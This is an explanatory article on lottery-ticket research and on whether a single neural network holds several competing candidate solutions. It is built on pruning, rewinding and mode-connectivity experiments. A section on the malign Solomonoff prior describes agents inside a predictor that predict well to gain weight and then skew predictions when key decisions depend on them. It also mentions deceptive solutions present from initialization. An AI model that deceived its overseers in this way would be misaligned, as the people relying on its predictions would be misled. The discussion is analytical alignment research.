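# Lottery tickets and sparse subnetworks: does one neural network hold several competing solutions?

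## What it would mean for one network to hold several candidate solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training adjusts those values until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Engineers can often delete more than 90% of the values from a trained network without hurting its accuracy. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large untrained network contains a small part that, trained alone, learns as well and as fast as the whole. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes later work in which small parts of random networks perform a task without any training of their values.

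Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, take such results as a sign that a network starts out holding many complete candidate solutions and that training mainly picks among them. This may be true of only some networks. To check it, we need to define what it means for a network to "hold" a solution.

### Weights, masks and subnetworks

The adjustable values are the network's weights. In a simple network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The most common rule, the ReLU, turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The units form layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and each layer feeds the next until the last one produces the answer, such as a score for each of the ten digits.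 We write $f(x; \theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$.

Initialization sets the network's weights to random values, usually small positive and negative numbers. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the examples. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose a little, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are both random, two runs on the same data end with different weights.

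Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than they need to fit their training examples. One of the smaller networks that Frankle and Carbin pruned has about 266,000 weights and learns from about 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Many different settings of the weights therefore fit the examples equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with a polynomial, a curve of the form $w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots$ up to some high power. If the data fall on a straight line, countless choices of the coefficients give curves that pass through every point, and many of these curves swing wildly in between. Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the power of $x$, and the fit settles on the straight line. The wild curves are still possible but receive a larger penalty. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias.

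After fitting, though, the polynomial has only one list of coefficients. Other curves would also have passed through the data, but the fitted polynomial does not contain them, even as smaller components. So overparameterization shows that many solutions are possible for one network design, but not whether a single trained network contains more than one.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight in a network. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask keeps some weights unchanged and sets the others to zero. The result is a subnetwork, written $f(x; m \odot \theta)$, where $m$ is the mask, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The network with all its connections in place is called the dense network. A network of 266,000 weights has $2^{266{,}000}$ possible masks, a number about 80,000 digits long, but the dense network's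 output is not a vote among the corresponding subnetworks.

A network's output need not be a fixed weighted average of its subnetworks' outputs. Take a single ReLU unit with two inputs and the weights 1 and −1. On the inputs (3, 2) it outputs 3 − 2 = 1. The subnetwork that keeps only the weight 1 outputs 3, and the subnetwork that keeps only the weight −1 outputs 0, because the ReLU turns −2 into zero. A weighted average of 3 and 0 equals 1 only if the first subnetwork has a weight of one third. On the inputs (2, 3), the whole unit outputs 0 and the subnetworks output 2 and 0, so the first subnetwork would need a weight of zero. No fixed weighting fits both cases. Anyone can cut a subnetwork out of a network, but it takes an experiment to establish whether the subnetwork was doing anything recognizable before the cut.

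### The Bayesian mixture

The picture of many solutions with votes comes from Bayesian statistics, where it has an exact meaning. A Bayesian mixture starts with a set of hypotheses $h$, each of which assigns probabilities to observations, and gives each one a prior weight $P(h)$. After the data $D$ come in, the weight of each hypothesis becomes its prior times the probability it gave to the data, divided by the total so that all the weights add up to one:

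$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

Write $w_h$ for this updated weight. The prediction for the next observation $y$ is then the weighted average of what the hypotheses predict:

$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_h w_h\,P(y \mid h, D)$$

Suppose a lamp has a 0.5 chance of lighting on each trial under hypothesis A and a 0.9 chance under hypothesis B. The priors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The lamp then lights five times in a row. The probability of that run is 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 under A and 0.9⁵ = 0.590 under B. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.028 for A and 0.059 for B, so B's weight is now 0.059 / (0.028 + 0.059), or about 68%.

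| Times the lamp has lit, without a miss | Weight of B | Mixture's probability that it lights next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 54% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.89 |

Both hypotheses are complete before the first trial, and the data change only their weights. Fitting the polynomial is different because learning changes the coefficients, and so the model itself. The lamp example also depends on the hypotheses disagreeing. If A and B had both given the lamp a 0.9 chance, no number of trials would have changed their weights.

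Weights that add up to one are not enough to make a mixture. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) discusses transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their attention mechanism combines information from different places in a text using weights that sum to one. The formula looks much like the one above, but that doesn't make the attention weights probabilities of hypotheses. Even a highly probable hypothesis hardly affects the prediction if its competitors predict the same thing.

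Statisticians do build Bayesian mixtures out of neural networks, but each hypothesis in such a mixture is a complete setting of all the weights. Wilson points out that a prior over weights induces a prior over functions. Averaging over this prior means averaging over many networks, whereas ordinary training returns just one. The stronger and odder alignment claim is that something like a mixture exists inside that single network. A preference for simple solutions does not establish this. Wilson discusses a bound on the error that one chosen hypothesis $h$ makes on new data, which is its training error plus a term that grows with $\log 1/P(h)$. The bound holds whether or not the learning procedure used the prior $P$. A network can thus generalize as though it had started out favoring simple hypotheses, even if it contains no list of hypotheses.

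### The malign-prior argument

The worry about one network holding several candidate solutions starts from an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It is a Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses are all possible programs. *Solomonoff induction*, a short explainer, describes it as taking every computable method of predicting future data from past data, weighting each by its simplicity, and updating the weights by comparing the predictions with what happens. Simplicity here means program length, and each extra bit halves the prior weight. The procedure needs infinite computing power, so it is a theoretical standard for prediction, not a practical tool.

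*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that expands an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains how such a mixture could go wrong. Several programs might predict what a certain person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and reads off the typing. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have their own reasons to simulate ours. The prior penalizes length but ignores running time, so an enormous computation with a short description counts as simple. Based on a comparison with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, the essay guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify a universe that gives rise to agents with goals.

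Some short programs may therefore contain agents. If those agents work out that someone is basing decisions on the mixture, they have a motive to predict accurately while that raises their program's weight, and then to skew the predictions when an important decision depends on them. The essay argues that this plan adds nothing to the program's length, because the program specifies only a universe and the agents living there arrive at the plan by reasoning. This answers the objection that a program which predicts well and later skews its predictions must be longer than one which simply predicts well, and so must carry less weight.

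*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is more guarded. It holds that the argument is not obviously flawed, because Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and agents in other universes might exploit this. But their universe must be simple and must produce a civilization that cares about influencing other universes. Every important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against the hypothesis that somebody is waiting to interfere. The essay ends with a guess that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

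Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, and whether it carries over depends partly on whether a network resembles a mixture. In Solomonoff induction, every program that contains a scheming agent has some weight before the first observation. If a network worked that way, a deceptive solution could be present from initialization, as some alignment writers have claimed, and training could only raise or lower its weight. If training instead builds solutions piece by piece, a harmful solution would not exist until training had built it. The danger would remain, but it would call for different precautions.

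*Deep learning as program synthesis* argues for comparing deep learning with Solomonoff induction, drawing on networks in which researchers have found algorithm-like structure. It presents the comparison as a hypothesis and acknowledges that gradient descent on continuous weights is nothing like a search through a list of programs. It proposes that both procedures may still arrive at simple programs that explain the data. That could be true even if a network never holds more than one such program at a time.

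### Four tests

Suppose a researcher points to some part of a network and calls it one of several hypotheses that the network holds. For the word to mean what it means in a Bayesian mixture, four things should be true of the candidate:

1. It predicts differently from its rivals on at least some inputs outside the training data.
2. It contributes to the output of the running network, and does not appear only once a mask has silenced everything else.
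3. Its share of the output follows how well it predicts.
4. Researchers can remove it without breaking its rivals.

Two small functions show what each test detects. Let $g_1(x) = x$ and $g_2(x) = x^2$, and let the training inputs be 0 and 1. Both functions return 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so they fit the training data equally well. A network whose output is $0.7\,g_1 + 0.3\,g_2$ gives 2.6 at $x = 2$, where $g_1$ alone gives 2 and $g_2$ alone gives 4. If the network instead contains two copies of $g_1$, its output at $x = 2$ is 2 for any shares that add up to one. Because the copies always make the same predictions, no data could be evidence for one over the other.

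We can also tell from the output of 2.6 that $g_2$ is contributing, because removing it and scaling the share of $g_1$ back up to one lowers the output to 2. The case would be different if the full network already gave 2, and $x^2$ appeared only when someone searched through masks until one happened to produce it. The ReLU unit with weights 1 and −1 is a small example of this, since on the inputs (3, 2) it outputs 3 only after the weight −1 is removed.

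Testing whether shares follow predictive success takes new data, because the two functions do equally well on the inputs 0 and 1, and a Bayesian mixture would leave their shares unchanged there. An extra example at $x = 2$ with the correct answer 4 should raise the share of $g_2$, but gradient descent on the two shares would raise it as well, so the rise cannot distinguish Bayesian weighting from ordinary curve fitting. An example at $x = 2$ with the answer 2.6 can distinguish them. Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 fit that answer exactly, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged no matter how often the example recurs. A Bayesian mixture assumes that one of its hypotheses is true, so it shifts toward $g_1$, whose prediction of 2 is nearer. If each hypothesis allows for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, five such examples take $g_1$ from 70% to more than 99%. The test requires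 only that shares rise and fall with predictive success, and agreement with Bayes' formula would be a stronger finding.

Whether one part can be removed without the other depends on how they connect. If separate machinery computes $x$ and $x^2$, a researcher can delete either and keep the other. But if the network computes $x^2$ by multiplying the result of the part that computes $x$ by $x$ again, deleting the machinery for $g_1$ also destroys $g_2$, even though the functions differ and both contribute to the output. In that case, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are two behaviours of one mechanism, whereas hypotheses A and B in the lamp example do not depend on each other.

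An experiment can address some of these tests without addressing them all. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In one, each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of ball types, and the transformer predicts the next ball. Two ideal predictors serve as reference points for its behaviour. The memorizing predictor assumes that the urn is one of those from training and averages over them, giving more weight to urns that match the balls so far. The generalizing predictor assumes that the urn could have any mix of ball types and predicts from the counts of each type so far. The two make different predictions on sequences from an urn that was not in training.

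With few training urns, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, they began close to the generalizing predictor and moved toward the memorizing one during training. Wurgaft and colleagues modeled this behavior as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on how well each predicts and how complex it is. With three fitted constants, the formula reproduced the transformers' predictions almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the two strategies differ and that the balance between them follows predictive success. However, the formula does not use the transformers' parameters, so it does not test contribution or removal, and it cannot show whether two mechanisms produce the blend or one mechanism produces an intermediate output.

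### Coexistence, multiplicity and redundancy

The phrase "many solutions" can mean three things. In coexistence within a network, one trained model uses several different solutions at the same time, as in $0.7\,g_1 + 0.3\,g_2$. In multiplicity across runs, each final model has one solution, but it differs between runs, so one run might end at $g_1$ and another at $g_2$. In redundancy, many masks or weight settings compute the same function, like the two copies of $g_1$. Only coexistence resembles a Bayesian mixture. The other two are much easier to demonstrate, and neither implies coexistence.

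*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if many distinct weight settings do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure returns an arbitrary one of them, and models that do equally well on the held-out data can behave quite differently in a new setting. These models meet the requirement that competing solutions make different predictions off the training data, but each solution is in a separate model from a separate training run, and no single output combines them.

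Even across runs, a large number of good solutions need not mean a large variety. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 models on tabular data and small images. Within each pool, only one random factor varied, either the starting weights, the order of the examples, or the units that dropout switched off during training. For each pool they measured how many models came close to the best one, how often those models disagreed about individual inputs, and whether models that agreed relied on the same input features. Varying the starting weights often gave fewer near-best models than varying the other factors did, but those models disagreed with one another more. A count of good subnetworks may likewise be a poor guide to how much they differ.

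Redundancy is the easiest of the three to mistake for coexistence, because it occurs inside a single model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. In a larger network that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that could each perform those layers' function.

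XOR has only four possible inputs, and all 85 subnetworks give the same answers on them, so they are one solution to the task that a researcher can cut out in 85 ways. The number of ways grows quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations, each consisting of a working subnetwork and a reading of its units as logic gates. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, although each network still had only one logic gate to compute. The 85 subnetworks might disagree on inputs such as 0.5 or 3, for which XOR has no answer. Comparing them there would be one way to look for competing solutions, but a researcher would still need to test whether any of those solutions affects the output while the rest of the network is running.

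## Winning tickets found by training, pruning and rewinding

Méloux and colleagues could try every subnetwork because their networks had only a handful of units. Larger networks call for a shortcut. The usual one is iterative magnitude pruning, which Frankle and Carbin used to find the first winning tickets:

1. Give the dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
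3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the surviving subnetwork, then repeat from step 3.

Suppose a network has five weights that start at 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and −0.4, and end training at 0.9, −0.02, 0.25, 0.6 and −0.5. The procedure deletes the second weight, because −0.02 is closest to zero, and resets the others to 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and −0.4. The fourth weight is kept even though its starting value was closest to zero, so ranking the weights by size before training would have deleted it instead. Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, which leaves about 51% after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. The resulting subnetwork has untrained weights, but the mask that selects them depends on many complete training runs.

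### The 2018 experiments

Frankle and Carbin's simplest network was LeNet-300-100, which has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and averaged the results over five runs. They measured training speed by the step at which the loss on held-out examples was lowest. With 21.1% of the weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest loss 38% sooner than the dense network. Accuracy peaked with 13.5% left, more than 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's. The subnetwork's speed and accuracy did not fall back to the dense network's until 3.6% of the weights were left, fewer than 10,000 of the original 266,000.

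The control experiment tested whether the pattern of connections was enough by keeping each mask but drawing new random starting weights from the same distribution. With 21% of the weights left, networks with the original starting weights reached their lowest loss 2.51 times faster than those with new ones and finished half a percentage point more accurate. With new starting weights, accuracy fell below the dense network's when 21.1% of the weights remained. With the original ones, this didn't happen until 2.9% remained.

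Frankle and Carbin found that the ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did. This contradicts the explanation that the ticket trained well because its weights began close to their final values. The starting values made the ticket easy to train, but training still had to change them a lot.

The pattern held on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The tests used three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. At best, the tickets learned 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than the dense networks, with 9% to 15% of the weights left. Their best accuracies were 3.3 to 3.5 points higher. The control was less clear-cut here, because at moderate levels of pruning the two smaller networks kept their accuracy with fresh weights and sometimes improved on it. This suggests that the mask alone had some benefit.

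Frankle and Carbin formulated the lottery ticket hypothesis from these results. Suppose the dense network $f(x; \theta_0)$ reaches its lowest held-out loss at training step $j$ with test accuracy $a$. According to the hypothesis, some mask $m$ keeps only a small share of the weights and gives a subnetwork $f(x; m \odot \theta_0)$ that reaches its lowest held-out loss at a step $j' \le j$ with test accuracy $a' \ge a$.

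### The conjecture they did not test

Frankle and Carbin also proposed an "untested conjecture" that stochastic gradient descent "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, and so are more likely to contain a good one.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is about a subnetwork trained alone, with every other weight set to zero. It can be true even if the same weights behaved quite differently while the dense network was training. Only the conjecture is about what happens inside the dense network, and only it resembles a set of candidates competing for selection.

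Summaries often conflate the hypothesis with the conjecture. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, describes the dense network as a search space in which training identifies the winning subnetworks, and presents this as part of the hypothesis. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) collected more than 30 quotations from papers, blog posts and teaching material that use the lottery to explain why large networks learn well. They suspect that a neutral name such as "trainable subnetworks hypothesis" would have caused less confusion. *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a survey from the alignment community, separates the two, describing the evidence for the hypothesis as fairly uncontroversial and the truth of the conjecture as unclear.

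Martinelli and colleagues tested whether containing a winning ticket is enough for a network to succeed. They trained "student" networks with four hidden units to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same size. They treated the starting weights of the students that succeeded almost perfectly as winning tickets, added one hidden unit with random weights to each, and trained again. Only about 65% of the enlarged networks succeeded, so a winning ticket was not sufficient.

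They found a similar effect in one of Frankle and Carbin's own convolutional networks. When they restored some of the pruned connections, with starting weights chosen to oppose the ticket's first training step as strongly as possible, accuracy fell. Because these weights were deliberately chosen to interfere, the result shows that surrounding weights can harm a ticket's training, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

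The lottery picture also predicts that failures should become much rarer as a network gets wider. A layer of eight hidden units contains 70 different groups of four. If a four-unit network failed 90% of the time and the groups were independent, all 70 would fail together with probability $0.9^{70}$, or about 0.06%. Martinelli and colleagues found that wider students did fail less often, but the rate fell far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts. The groups share units, and the training signal to every weight depends on the error of the whole network's output, so a ticket inside a larger network is not trained as it would be alone. It can succeed there only if the remaining weights also settle at values where they do no harm.

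Martinelli and colleagues prefer a geometrical explanation for why size helps. A small network can get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change increases the loss. Adding a unit generally turns that setting into a saddle point, which has at least one downhill direction, so training can continue. This explanation does not require the network to contain complete candidate solutions at the start. They allow that something like a lottery may occur in special cases, such as simplified networks whose units can be analyzed separately. But their student networks are a counterexample to the idea that a good ticket is bound to win.

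### Why the recipe failed on larger networks

The hypothesis itself soon ran into trouble. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, repeated the comparison between original and fresh starting weights on larger CIFAR-10 networks, and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. These are their results for a 50-layer network after pruning removed 80% of its weights in one go:

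| Initial learning rate | Dense network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, fresh random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The original starting weights helped only at the small learning rate, which gave worse networks overall. They made no real difference at the rate most people use. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the final weights near their starting values, so the starting values matter more. When they removed whole filters instead of individual weights, the original starting weights did not help at either rate.

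Frankle and Carbin had met the same problem. On VGG-19, a network with 20 million weights, they found no winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1 until they added a warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero. They then found winning tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights left. They replied to Liu and colleagues that new random starting weights work as long as plenty of connections remain, and that the original starting weights become important under heavier pruning. That is a fair reply for VGG-19 with a warmup, but no settings they tried produced winning tickets at 0.1 in their 20-layer residual network.

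The success of the warmup suggested that sparse networks are especially sensitive to large weight updates at the start of training. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) therefore changed step 4 of the recipe to rewind the surviving weights to their values at an early training step $k$, rather than reset them to their values at initialization. The restated hypothesis is that if the dense network trains in $T$ steps, there is a mask $m$ and a step $k$ much smaller than $T$ such that training from $m \odot \theta_k$ reaches the dense network's accuracy within the remaining $T - k$ steps.

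Rewinding to a step early in training made the recipe work without changing the learning rate. Step 100 was early enough for VGG-19, and step 500 for the 20-layer network. The original recipe had failed on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, but rewinding to 4.4% of the way through training produced a subnetwork of ResNet-50 with 70% fewer weights and no loss of accuracy.

### The step at which runs become stable

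It is not obvious why a few hundred steps should make such a difference. To find out, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They then moved in a straight line from one set of final weights, $W_1$, to the other, $W_2$, and measured the error $E$ at 30 points along the way. The height of the error barrier is

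$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big)$$

If both copies have 8% error on CIFAR-10 and a network halfway between them has 90% error, the same as random guessing, the barrier is 82 percentage points high. If the error stays flat between the two copies, they have linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable from step $k$ when the barrier was below 2 points.

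LeNet was stable from initialization. For every larger network, the barrier between copies made at initialization reached the error of random guessing, so a different order of examples was enough to make networks with identical starting weights end in separate regions. But all these networks became stable early in training. Later copies had fewer steps in which to drift apart. To check that this did not explain their lower barriers, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of two networks for the full number of steps starting from step $k$, and the barriers hardly changed.

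They then ran the same test on heavily pruned subnetworks. The accuracies in the table are for subnetworks reset all the way to initialization. The last two columns show when in training the dense network and the pruned subnetwork each became stable.

| Network and data | Dense accuracy | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, fresh random weights | Dense network stable from | Subnetwork stable from |
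|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | start | start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 16% | 3.5% |

In the four larger networks, the original starting weights were not meaningfully better than fresh ones. The subnetworks reached the dense network's accuracy only when Frankle and colleagues rewound them to about the step at which they became stable. The lower learning rates and warmups that had made the original recipe work also made the subnetworks stable from initialization. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small changes to the starting weights grow during training, cites later work with a similar finding, that lower learning rates, larger batches and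 warmups all make training more stable.

The link between stability and accuracy holds only for very sparse networks. Dense ResNet-20 is unstable at initialization and still reaches 91.7% accuracy, and a random subnetwork that keeps more than 80% of its weights can match it. When few weights remain, noise early in training seems to cause damage that later training can't repair, although the experiments establish only a correlation.

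A barrier is also limited evidence of different solutions, because one can appear between two networks that hold the same solution. Suppose one unit in a layer detects vertical edges and another detects horizontal ones. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing what the network computes. But averaging the weights of the swapped and unswapped networks gives two units that each detect a mix of both edges, which can raise the loss. So the high barriers between copies show that training reached different regions of weight space, but those regions could hold different solutions (multiplicity across runs) or the same solution with its units in a different order (redundancy).

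### Whether the ticket is fixed at initialization

The original claim holds for LeNet. The starting weights and the mask are enough to determine the outcome, whatever the order of the examples. For the larger networks, the search found no such ticket at initialization with ordinary training settings. Frankle and colleagues call rewound subnetworks "matching" instead of "winning tickets", because the lottery refers to initialization and these weights have already had some training.

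The ImageNet results are even harder to reconcile with a solution that is present from the start. The pruned ResNet-50 was stable from epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the dense network was not stable until epoch 18. Between those epochs, the dense network could still have ended up in regions separated by a barrier, depending on the order of the examples. The mask narrows the possible regions, but it came from a finished training run, so it contains information that was not available at epoch 5.

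Large networks may still contain trainable sparse subnetworks at initialization, since magnitude pruning is only one way to search for them and a better method might find them. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds subnetworks near initialization with accuracy similar to or better than rewinding achieves, but it calls efficient search at this stage an open problem.

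The particular starting weights may also be less special than the 2018 control suggested. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that a mask fails on fresh weights largely because it no longer lines up with the units. A mask made for a network whose third unit detects vertical edges will cut the wrong connections in a network where the seventh unit detects them. They trained two dense networks from different random starts, matched the units that responded most similarly to the training images, and reordered the first network's mask to fit the second. The reordered mask worked better than the original on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 its advantage grew with heavier pruning.

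This fits poorly with the idea of one lucky random initialization, because a second initialization can use the same pattern of connections once the pattern is reordered. But in these networks, neither the reordered mask nor the standard ticket did well when trained from step 0, and both improved with rewinding. Finding the right order also required training the second dense network to the end.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) reaches a compatible view using small networks that compute logical formulas. It describes a ticket as a family of locations from which sparse training can reconstruct the features it needs, not as a lucky set of weights that already encodes them.

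### Tickets in other settings, and in Bayesian networks

Researchers have since found tickets beyond image classification. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) extended the method to language tasks and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and used rewinding by default. Others have reported tickets in BERT, an early transformer language model, and in networks that process graphs. Scale remains a problem. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) notes that tickets are hard to find on more demanding tasks when pruning is heavy enough to be of interest. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) combines ticket search with active learning, where a model helps choose which examples people should label, and still treats rewinding as more reliable in deeper networks.

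*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026) studies Bayesian neural networks, which replace each weight with a probability distribution. In this study each distribution was a bell curve, and training adjusted its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prediction was the average output of the network over ten complete sets of weights drawn from these curves.

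They applied iterative magnitude pruning to Bayesian versions of two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Twenty rounds of pruning left about 1.2% of the weights. They compared rules for choosing which weights to delete. Ranking weights by the size of the mean, $|\mu|$, worked well, and ranking them by $|\mu|/\sigma$ worked about as well. The subnetworks mostly matched their dense counterparts until about 90% of the weights were gone. In the convolutional networks, subnetworks with fresh starting weights or with a mask reshuffled within each layer came close to the ticket's accuracy. The transformer needed both its original mask and its original starting weights.

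Kuhn and colleagues also copied tickets from ordinary networks into Bayesian ones, using the ordinary weights as the means of the Bayesian weight distributions. This worked nearly as well for the convolutional networks and cut computing time by up to half.

This is a standard Bayesian mixture over weight settings. All ten draws use the same mask, and the method does not assign probabilities to different tickets. The draws are also unlikely to represent very different solutions, because each weight has a single bell curve, independent of the others. Kuhn and colleagues note that such approximations work poorly when good weight settings form several separate clusters. The experiment shows that a distribution over weights can survive pruning, which helps make Bayesian networks more efficient, but it does not show whether an ordinary network contains competing tickets.

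### The four tests

A ticket does not pass the first test, which is to make different predictions from competing subnetworks, because these experiments produce no competing subnetworks. Iterative pruning produces a nested series, so the subnetwork with 3.5% of the weights is part of the one with 21%. To look for disagreement, researchers would have to run tickets from separate searches on the same inputs and compare their predictions.

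The evidence that the ticket contributed to the dense network's performance is indirect. Pruning keeps the weights that are largest at the end of dense training, and after some retraining they usually recover the dense network's accuracy, so they probably contributed much of its performance. The ticket is therefore a compressed version of the final solution, but it's unclear whether it was a distinct candidate earlier in training. *Exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* credits the alignment researcher John Wentworth with the objection that pruning is itself a powerful form of optimization. Pruning can change what the surviving units compute, as it did for the ReLU unit with weights 1 and −1.

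None of these studies measured shares of the output, so there is nothing to compare with predictive success. Weight size is not a sound substitute, because weights can grow as training builds a solution, whether or not a rival solution is losing its share of the output.

Nobody removed a winning ticket and looked for another solution in the remaining weights. The results of Martinelli and colleagues suggest that the ticket could not be cleanly separated, since the weights outside it affect how it trains. Even if the remaining weights learned the task, this would not show that they had held a second solution all along, because randomly chosen subnetworks of VGG-16 can learn CIFAR-10 to full accuracy with about a fifth of the weights.

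## Whether tickets from one network are different solutions or the same one relearned

One dense network can produce many trained sparse networks. A researcher can retrain a ticket with the examples in a new order, or repeat the whole search from the same starting weights and get a different mask. If the dense network held several solutions, some of these sparse networks should make different predictions from others. Disagreement, the fraction of test inputs on which two models predict different classes, measures this directly. Accuracy alone can't show this, because two models that are each right 75% of the time may fail on the same inputs or on different ones.

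### Retraining a ticket

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) asked why tickets train well when most sparse networks do not. They first looked at gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient, which is roughly proportional to how much the loss falls in one small training step. Sparse networks with ordinary random starting weights tend to have poor gradient flow, so they learn little at first. Tickets had poor gradient flow too, so Evci and colleagues looked for another explanation in the trained network that the mask came from.

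They gradually removed weights from a dense network as it trained, which left a sparse network with trained weights, the "pruned network". They then rewound its surviving weights to get a ticket, and trained the ticket five times with different random seeds. As a control, they put new random weights under the same mask and trained those five times as well. They did this for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with 95% of the weights removed, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80% removed. They rewound the LeNet-5 weights to initialization and the ResNet-50 weights to about the sixth epoch.

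The tickets began a little closer to the pruned network than the controls, which started from random weights, and ended much closer. On LeNet-5, the straight-line distance in weight space before training was 13.6 for the tickets and 17.5 for the controls. After training, the tickets were less than a third as far from the pruned network as the controls were. On ResNet-50, the final distances were 39 for the tickets and 216 for the controls. The tickets also had linear mode connectivity with the pruned network, while a barrier separated the controls from it.

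Nearby weights do not guarantee similar answers, so Evci and colleagues also compared predictions. They measured the accuracy of an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. An ensemble of five networks that make the same mistakes is no better than one of them, while networks with different mistakes can correct each other. These are the results for ResNet-50, including five networks that they pruned separately from different random starts:

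| Group of five networks | Average accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Gain, in points | Disagreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket, retrained | 75.73% | 76.27% | 0.54 | 8.9% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.16% | 74.05% | 2.89 | 20.4% |
| Separately pruned networks | 75.65% | 77.80% | 2.15 | 16.2% |

The retrained tickets disagreed less than half as often as the networks that shared only their mask. Part of that difference comes from accuracy. Two models can disagree about a picture only if at least one of them is wrong, so less accurate models can disagree more often. Dividing disagreement by the average error rate roughly corrects for this, and gives 0.37 for the tickets, 0.71 for the networks that shared only their mask and 0.67 for the separately pruned ones. After this correction, keeping the mask but starting from new random weights produces about as much variety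 as pruning separately.

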